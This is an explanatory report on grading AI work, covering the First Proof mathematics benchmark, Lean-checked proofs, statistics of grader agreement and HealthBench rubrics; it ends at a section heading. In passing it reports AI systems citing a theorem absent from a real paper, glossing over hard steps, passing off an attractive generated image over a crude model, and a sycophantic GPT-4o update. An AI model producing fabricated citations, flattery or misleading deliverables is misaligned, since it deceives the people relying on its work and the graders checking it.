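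The editors' summaries describe three solutions that divided the referees. For one of ProofCouncil's solutions, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other chose minor revisions. For another, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. All three referees of a ChatGPT solution recommended major revisions, but one considered it borderline with rejection. None of these differences affected whether a solution passed.

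This is only moderately reassuring. The referees could ask one another questions about the mathematics, so their judgements were not completely independent. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also reports that some answers fell near the pass mark. It credits ProofCouncil with six or seven correct answers and ChatGPT with four or five.

If the referees worked eight hours a day, the meeting took 480 hours of expert time, or about 12 hours per solution and four to six hours per referee's report. At $100 an hour, their time was worth $48,000, more than five times the combined computing bill, although First Proof offered them only modest research funding. Scientific American notes that journals usually take half a year or more to review a proof. First Proof took 13 days from the first test run to the published verdicts, largely because it had the referees ready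 when the solutions arrived. The whole round took 88 days from the announcement in March.

### The third batch

The third batch kept almost the same schedule. The organisers collected problems in August and September, ran five systems from 2 to 5 October, gathered 30 reviewers on 8 and 9 October, and published the results on 14 October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

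ProofCouncil, now using newer models, had nine passes and GPT-6 Astra had seven, well ahead of the rest. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other results as four passes for the academic harness MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3. Computing costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

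Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with a pass at 0.5 and zero for no answer. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is greater than one half, so a system that can estimate its own chances does best by leaving the hardest problems blank. Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, which saved the referees about 60 hours at the second batch's rate of 12 hours per solution.

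First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This count seems to credit ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors. The comparison with June is also rough because the problems were new and the limit for the human proofs had risen from eight pages to 12.

### Why better answers take longer to check

Referees can reject hopeless proofs quickly. Momus's solution to problem 4 stated two inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted them by noting that the two sides grow at different rates when all lengths are multiplied by the same number. A proof that is almost right can take hours, because the referee has to find the step that fails or be convinced that there isn't one.

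Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems' solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the difficult ones, which made grading harder. One solution explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Another, ChatGPT's answer to problem 8, was clear until the crucial step, where it gave a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" and cited several important works that had nothing to do with the claim.

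A wrong citation can also look right. On problem 5, ChatGPT needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guaranteed the property only *almost* everywhere. The exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem, and the editors say that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to a numbered proposition in a real paper, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader who didn't know the paper would have had to look it up.

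Some gaps take a long time to grade because the unproved claim may be true. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a claim that it attributed to the literature. The referees found that the claim wasn't there, but they thought it was probably correct and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, which was in effect the system's job.

Even a correct solution can take a long time to read if its approach is unfamiliar. ProofCouncil's unusual solution to problem 5, on stochastic differential equations, proved something slightly stronger than the human proof, so the referees could not simply compare the two. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that mathematicians took hours to decipher them.

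These examples show why checking may get harder, but First Proof has not published hours per solution, so nobody can measure the trend. The third batch had up to 45 solutions, and about as many referees still graded them in two days. Better writing could make grading easier. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, which First Proof calls a substantial improvement. Exposition was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for it.

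Graders need more time to find each error as answers improve. Suppose a referee spends five hours on each proof. If half the proofs are wrong, the referee finds a wrong one every ten hours on average, but if only one in twenty is wrong, it takes 100 hours.

The number of proofs is rising too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers at once. Refereeing them at 12 hours each would take about 8,700 hours, or 18 meetings the size of the one at Harvard. The total is probably higher, because a full research paper probably takes longer to referee than a solution of at most 12 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

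### What the delay costs

By the time a grade appears, a newer model may have replaced the one the evaluator tested. First Proof's records give a rough idea of how often new models come out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the leading model in December 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by the end of April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra by early October. That is an average of at least one new version every three months or so.

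Thirteen days of testing and grading fit easily into three months, but a buyer has several companies to watch. Suppose three companies each release a model every 90 days, on unrelated dates. The chance that at least one new model appears during a wait of *t* days is

1 − (1 − *t*/90)³

This is 37% for 13 days and almost 100% for 88 days, the length of First Proof's whole second round. An evaluator can avoid most of the longer wait by preparing problems and booking referees before the models come out, as First Proof did, but has to do this again for every round.

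A problem loses most of its value as a test once it is published with its solution. Developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a later model might then repeat the published proof. Even without training on them, others soon reuse the problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, expected companies that had stayed out of the second batch to test their own systems on its problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of its own system on the third batch's problems, in which a language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers. Those answers were withheld from the system while it worked, but outsiders can't easily verify that answers were withheld in every such test.

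Keeping the problems secret would let an evaluator reuse them, but other mathematicians could not check the verdicts. Even a private test carries some risk, because the company that runs the model receives the questions. For the preliminary tests in April, First Proof used only services that promised not to keep data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers could not screen the problems against it, and it later solved five of them.

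Late grades are least useful for deciding whether to release a model. First Proof's grades can't inform that decision, because it tests only models that are already public. Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. They wanted to help mathematicians, who can't use those models, and grades that arrive two weeks later are still valuable for that purpose. Some findings also remain useful after newer models replace the ones tested. For example, in both graded batches, ProofCouncil solved the most problems, and missing or wrong citations were common.

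A developer could reasonably wait two weeks for similar grading of a final version before release. But a team that tried 27 versions in turn and waited 13 days for the grades on each would need 351 days. Once a model is public, problems can also develop faster than experts can grade it. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days of releasing it. An evaluation on First Proof's schedule, begun on the day of release, would have finished more than a week after the withdrawal began.

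### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can sometimes avoid the wait for referees. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that already have one, including the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Hales announced a proof of that conjecture in 1998. After years of work, the journal's referees were only "99% certain" of it, and the main paper appeared in 2005. Hales and others finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

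Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, took a day. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, written with Anthropic's Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code, on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written programs accepted the proof. In contrast, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an expert had been reviewing a separate, 940-page human manuscript on the same problem for months, and that it was still undergoing major revision.

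For their benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean. Lean checks the proofs, so no referees need to read them, however long they are. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

Part of the human work now comes earlier, in writing the formal statement correctly. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was nearly wrong. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one and assigned it by default. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement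 excludes the point. Alpöge's proof could be certified in a day partly because experts had done this work years before.

Few results have such a carefully prepared statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains which tests AI-generated Lean code needs before anyone relies on it. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), notes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

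Writing a formal proof can also take months. Fukui, a psychiatrist new to Lean, spent that long working with AI coding agents to try to formalise a 60-page argument about magic squares. The attempt revealed that the argument relied on an unproved claim. A journal's reviewer had guessed that the paper was wrong but could not say where. AI is making formalisation faster, and in September 2026 Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days.

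Even so, Lean confirms only that a proof is correct. Referees also judge whether people can understand it, whether it matters, and whether it credits earlier work. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof when he released it. Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch would have been difficult to grade with Lean, because it asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning something natural that they count, and no formal statement defines "natural". Three systems gave different correct interpretations. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest and called the other two slightly unnatural.

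Answers to most open-ended questions can't be checked the way a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be. A proof checker needs an exact statement of what the answer must establish, and rules that decide whether each step follows. A patient's question about ibuprofen and warfarin has neither in complete form. A program could look up the two drugs in a database of interactions and flag a dangerous recommendation. But someone had to judge the clinical studies behind the database, and the program can't determine whether the reply asked about the right symptoms or whether a frightened patient would understand it. Fukui makes the same point about medicine and the social sciences, where a computer can re-run an analysis but can't decide whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to. Similarly, a program can check the arithmetic in a price quote in seconds, but someone who knows the business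 has to judge whether the quote offers what the customer needs.

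## How far expert graders agree

In OpenAI's GDPval tests, two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time. Even two experts in the medical equipment business, for example, may disagree about whether a price quote is good. The 71% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts would have agreed by chance, how OpenAI counted ties, and how much the pieces of work differed in quality.

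### Four measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. It can be high simply because one grade is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each grader gave out the same grades as before but assigned them to answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

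Suppose two graders accept or reject 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. The result depends on how many answers they accept.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Only one accepts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Each accepts 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |

If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each accepts 90%, by chance alone they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 1%. Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they still agree on 90% but each accepts half, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to catch bad advice, because when one grader rejects an answer, the other also rejects it 50% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

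*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a result very close to the first case. On a yes-or-no criterion called "Complete", annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.41. These figures imply that they agreed on about 88% of answers. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85 for the same data. The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement was wider in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers. For one criterion, the human raters were unanimous on 93% of answers, yet their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15.

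That study used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement within answers with the disagreement in the whole set of grades:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the average disagreement between two grades of the same answer, and *Dₑ* is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole set. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, so grades of 1 and 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of grades of 4 and 5.

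The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, divides the variation in numerical scores into parts:

ICC = *V*(answers) / (*V*(answers) + *V*(graders) + *V*(error))

*V*(answers) is the variation between answers that the graders have in common, *V*(graders) is the variation from some graders being stricter than others, and *V*(error) is the remaining variation. A second version of the ICC leaves out *V*(graders), which makes sense if only the order of the answers matters. Researchers also report separate ICCs for a single grader's scores and for a panel's average. If the single-grader ICC is positive, the panel's ICC is always higher.

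| Measure | Suitable data |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any grades, if the reader can also see how common each one was |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, from two graders who judged the same answers (a weighted version handles ordered grades) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scores from any number of graders, even with some grades missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more graders |

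### Why figures from different studies don't compare

If one grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 points, and a stricter grader gives them 1, 2 and 3, the measures produce the following results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared differences | 0.55 |
| ICC, counting strictness | 0.67 |
| ICC, ignoring strictness | 1.00 |

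All five are correct. The graders never give the same grade, but they agree perfectly about which answer is better and by how much. So two studies could report 0.55 and 1.00 even if their graders behaved identically.

Even plain percentages depend on what counts as agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them gave the same answer to 92% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.34. With three options per question, at least two of three people guessing at random would match 78% of the time.

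Some studies report only the percentage of agreement, without correcting for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations report agreement, mentions an influential OpenAI study that had 40 contractors rank model outputs and reported uncorrected agreement of 72% to 77%. The grading scale also affects agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and language models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

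Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If graders' errors have a variance of 1 and the quality of the answers also has a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.50. If the same graders score a more similar set of answers, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.20, even though their errors are no larger. For the same reason, almost any panel will look reliable on a test that mixes excellent and terrible answers.

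### Agreement on professional work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H₁* and *H₂* are two experts' judgements of the same sample, their agreement is

1 − |*H₁* − *H₂*|

If one grader calls a tie and the other has a clear preference, that counts as half an agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between OpenAI's automatic grader and the experts. The researchers considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the grades are ordered, but alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered grades.

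Two experts with the same overall preferences who judged at random would agree at least 50% of the time under this formula. The experts' agreement after correcting for chance is therefore at most 0.42. The 50% floor also makes the five-point gap between the automatic grader and the experts matter more. The experts exceeded the floor by about 21 points and the automatic grader by about 16, so the automatic grader achieved at most about three-quarters of the experts' margin over chance. These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automatic grader could not grade reliably.

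OpenAI also asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, and in 23% of their ratings they judged the model's work better than the human's. They most often judged it acceptable but not as good, and they called it catastrophic in only about 3% of ratings. Many of the original decisions were probably close, which would explain some of the disagreement. Brand and Burnham suggest that experts may also have differed in how much they judged as a paying customer would and how much they judged by superficial features.

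The evaluators for *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark of freelance projects, had more explicit instructions. They compared an AI agent's work with the human original and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the human work had small flaws, they had to forgive similar flaws in the AI's. They were asked to spend at most 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, since they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Three evaluators voted, and the majority decided the final verdict. The researchers had first tried rubrics for individual projects, but a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

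Agreement on whether to accept the work was 94.4%, compared with GDPval's 71%. But no agent succeeded on more than 2.5% of the projects, so someone who rejected everything would have matched the final verdict at least 97.5% of the time. If 94.4% is the average for pairs of evaluators, and the majority accepted about 1.8% of the work (the average for the six agents), kappa was between 0.14 and 0.36. Kappa could have been somewhat higher, because the researchers later checked every acceptance and may have overturned some.

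The low kappa doesn't mean the verdicts were wrong. Two of the researchers rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected, which suggests that such errors affected less than 6% of projects. The evaluators were evidently good at recognising bad work, but they had too little good work to judge for the study to show how consistently they would recognise it.

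In a separate test from the same benchmark, evaluators choose the better of two AI agents' work or call a tie. Two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and preferred opposite agents 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one chose an agent and the other called a tie. GDPval's formula gives half credit for those cases, which would raise agreement to 75.5%, above GDPval's own figure.

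### Agreement on writing

In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest agreement among expert graders. Their benchmark has 1,302 Chinese writing tasks in 12 genres, including fiction, speeches and contracts. For 221 of these tasks, they collected answers from nine language models and recruited 36 people with a background in writing to grade them. After training, two graders scored each of the 1,989 texts from 1 to 5. Their scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87.

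The correlation is higher partly because it ignores differences in strictness and counts close scores as partial agreement, whereas ordinary kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Even 0.71 may overstate how well the graders agreed. The five graders who had agreed most with the others later rechecked all the scores, and if the researchers calculated kappa after that check, it doesn't measure agreement between independent graders. The models also ranged from strong to fairly weak, which makes it easier for graders to agree.

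In an earlier stage of the project, two experts independently chose the best of four texts, one by a professional writer and three by language models. They agreed 96.7% of the time. Because they chose the human text in about 90% of cases, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.83, which is very high. The models were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, and their stories and speeches were apparently easy to tell from a professional's.

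| Judgement | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: human or model, half credit for ties | 70.8% | at least 50% | at most 0.42 |
| Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | 94.4% | 91% to 93% | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Remote Labor Index: which of two agents | 56.9% | at least 33% | at most 0.36 |
| HoWToBench: best of four texts | 96.7% | about 80% | about 0.83 |

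After correction for chance agreement, the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% falls to about the same level as the two much lower percentages. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, who agreed on 72.1% of their choices between answers, also had a kappa of 0.42. Kappas around 0.4 seem to be common when people compare work that is not obviously different in quality, although these studies are too different for an average to mean much.

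### What happens as models improve

Experts should find it harder to agree when a model's work is nearly as good as a professional's. GDPval provides some direct evidence of this, since agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts could more easily tell those models' work from the human's and preferred it less often.

Some of that decline would happen even if graders remained equally consistent. If two graders each prefer the model's work with probability *q* and there are no ties, their chance agreement is

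*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

A fall in raw agreement is not enough to show that experts have become worse at telling good work from bad, because chance agreement also falls as a model's win rate approaches 50%. GPT-4o beat the human expert 12.5% of the time, so two graders would agree 78% of the time by chance. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which lowers chance agreement to 52%. Graders with the same kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.4 would agree on about 87% of GPT-4o's work and 71% of GPT-5's.

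The Remote Labor Index would be a good place to look for a real decline in agreement. Its researchers predicted that evaluators would agree less as the AI agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The best agent's success rate then rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the 15.8% beside the original agreement figure of 94.4%, which was measured when almost every project failed. If agents succeeded on 40% of projects, evaluators would agree 52% of the time by chance, and the old figure would not show how far they agree.

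Raw agreement almost certainly falls as models approach expert quality, but nobody has yet shown how much of the fall remains after correcting for chance. To measure that, the same panel would have to grade old and new models together and report kappa for each. Disagreement also matters more as models improve, because more of their answers are near the pass mark. None of the split verdicts in First Proof's second batch changed whether a solution passed, but split verdicts are more likely to change the result when many solutions are borderline.

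### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of why experts disagree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The rubric described each score level, and before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

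They still agreed poorly. These are the results for four of the eight qualities.

| Quality | ICC, one grader | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

Jafari and colleagues follow conventions that rate an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions. Active listening had the best figures of the eight qualities. The psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more about replies to suicidal users than about replies on ADHD. Their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies to suicidal users and 0.46 for replies on ADHD.

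One explanation is that the replies were too similar in quality, which lowers the ICC. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, so most replies were probably decent. But that can't explain why the disagreement was so one-sided. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of cases and a lower one in 15%.

The gap was widest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, C said a high grade required the model to have explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help. The disagreement came from different views of what an AI should do for a vulnerable person, rather than from misreading the replies. Jafari and colleagues consider both views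 clinically defensible.

With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is in the profession. The harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper says both that 5 is the best score on every scale and that higher harm scores mean more harm. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain a disagreement as consistent as the one on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

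### Why graders disagree and what helps

Expert graders can disagree because one of them made a mistake, a criterion is unclear, or their professional judgements genuinely differ, and each cause calls for a different response.

Graders are likely to make mistakes when a flaw is hidden. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety reports that its attractive picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could easily have been fooled. Training helps reduce such errors, and the benchmark's training materials warned evaluators about common tricks and faults in AI work. It also helps to give graders more time and to ask for their reasons, which a colleague can then check. A grader who has made a mistake will usually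 change the grade when someone points out the flaw.

Careful graders can interpret an unclear criterion differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was just below 0.4, less than half that of a panel of three language models. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to one question, where the regulations gave no rule, so better training in the existing rules could not have helped. Without those answers, the examiners' alpha rose to 0.73, close to the language models' 0.79.

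*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) notes that vague criteria and badly described levels lower agreement, and that graders tend to revise their criteria as they see more answers. It therefore makes sense to test a rubric on a few dozen answers and rewrite the criteria that cause trouble before the main grading begins. The Remote Labor Index team did something similar, revising its instructions and auditing evaluators until agreement on a sample reached at least 85%.

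But an evaluator can also raise agreement by making the criterion worse. If the rubric for a medical answer said only "give one point for each paragraph", graders would agree almost perfectly, but their scores wouldn't measure anything important. An evaluator should therefore first ask the graders what they were trying to measure. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* also found that raters' total scores could be stable even when they disagreed on individual criteria, so an evaluator who needs only the total may not need to fix every criterion.

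One added sentence, such as "a reply must say that it comes from an AI to score above 2", would probably have made the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries agree, but only by siding with C. A could apply the rule correctly and still think it a bad one. Clarifying a rule can therefore help show why graders disagree. If they accept the clarified rule, the wording was at fault, and if they apply it under protest, they disagree about what makes a good answer.

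An organisation may have good reasons to choose a side. For example, a company that runs a mental health chatbot needs a policy on disclaimers and can tell its graders to enforce it. It should then describe the result as compliance with its policy, not as psychiatrists' shared judgement. If nobody has the authority to choose, evaluators should report the spread of grades. On boundaries, with a pass mark of 3, psychiatrist A would have passed every reply and psychiatrist C at most 8%. A reader learns much more from those two figures than from an average score, which represents neither psychiatrist's view. Jafari and colleagues also recommend preserving expert disagreement instead of averaging it away.

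### Does the majority get it right?

Evaluators often settle disagreements by majority vote. If each of three graders is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Three graders who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. But when most graders would miss an error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single grader is. If each grader has only a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority of three will catch it 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8%. One grader who can point to such an error should therefore outweigh everyone who missed it. The Remote Labor Index team didn't rely on votes alone, and personally checked each piece of AI work that the evaluators had accepted.

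In a large-scale example from translation research, many graders were consistently wrong, at least by professional standards. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to reassess leading systems from the 2020 WMT competition, for English into German and Chinese into English. The professionals read each sentence in context and marked the errors. A translation generally lost five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, while the crowd workers' scores had not reliably separated the two.

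The professionals used a different method, which might explain some of the difference. But professionals who gave only overall scores also favoured the human translations, so expertise seems to have mattered too.

A vote is even less useful when experts differ in their professional judgement. A panel with two psychiatrists like A would pass almost every reply on boundaries, while one with two like C would fail almost all of them. Both majorities would be clear, but they would mainly reflect whom the evaluator had hired.

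### What extra graders buy

For random errors, more graders do help, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much. If one grader's scores have reliability *R*, the average of *k* similar graders has reliability

*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.50) / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75. The formula holds because averaging *k* independent errors divides their variance by *k*. At a reliability of 0.50, the variance that graders share equals the variance of one grader's errors. If both are 1, averaging three graders' scores cuts the error variance to 1/3, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

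| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The top row is realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of interview excerpts, and single ratings had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. The formula gives 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three ratings, and the researchers found the averages acceptable. The other two rows are close to the psychiatrists' figures for all scores together (0.269) and for boundaries (0.087). Reaching 0.75 would take nine such psychiatrists for all scores together and 32 for boundaries, and the result would be repeatable but still only an average of conflicting views.

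Extra graders matter most when a decision depends on one answer, because averaging a model's scores over hundreds of tasks removes much of the random error. When comparing models, having the same people grade all of them is often more important than adding graders. If A had graded one model and C another, the model graded by A would have had an advantage of about half a point. HoWToBench avoided this by having each grader score all nine models' answers to the same task.

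Adding graders does not remove a bias that they all share. Suppose scores vary for three unrelated reasons: the answers' true quality (variance 1), a preference for long answers that every grader shares (variance 1), and each grader's own errors (variance 2). One grader's reliability is then (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, because anything the graders agree on counts toward reliability, whether or not it reflects quality.

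| Graders | Reliability | Share of the variation due to true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 50% |

Reliability would approach perfection, but half of the variation in the final scores would still come from length. The agreement statistics would not reveal this bias, since the graders would agree more closely than they would without it. To detect it, an evaluator has to alter the answers, for example by padding some with empty sentences or planting errors in others, and then check whether the grades respond as they should.

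## Rubrics and language models in place of expert graders

An evaluator can avoid most of the cost of expert grading by having experts list once what a good answer to each question contains. An LLM grader then checks every new answer against that list. Mercor's AI Productivity Index works this way, and so does HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025.

### How HealthBench works

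HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the median conversation has 11 criteria. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model writes the next reply in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades that reply by judging whether it meets each criterion, one at a time.

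Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what a reply should contain, and negative ones describe mistakes. The score for a reply is

score = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ sum of all the positive points

HealthBench averages this over all conversations. A rubric of this kind for the question about ibuprofen and warfarin might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
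|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 10 |
| Names bleeding as the reason | 6 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 4 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin without asking a doctor | −8 |

A reply that meets the first three criteria scores 20/20 = 1 if it avoids the fourth, but 12/20 = 0.6 if it tells the patient to stop the warfarin. Good points can therefore partly offset dangerous advice, as in any weighted total. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria.

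Grading with a language model instead of physicians saves a lot of time and money. If a physician needed one minute per criterion, checking 48,562 criteria would take about 800 hours for each system tested and cost about $80,000 at $100 an hour.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians instead of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* lists the benchmark's three subjects as care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics, as well as answers in their own specialties, for which they had unlimited time and web access. Their answers scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms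 doctors on clinical tasks*.

The physicians could score 43.7 without being mostly wrong, because a physician who writes three correct sentences loses points for every listed item they leave out, whether or not a colleague would have noticed its absence. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning product, but its direct comparisons also favored its model. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians.

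### Testing the grader against physicians

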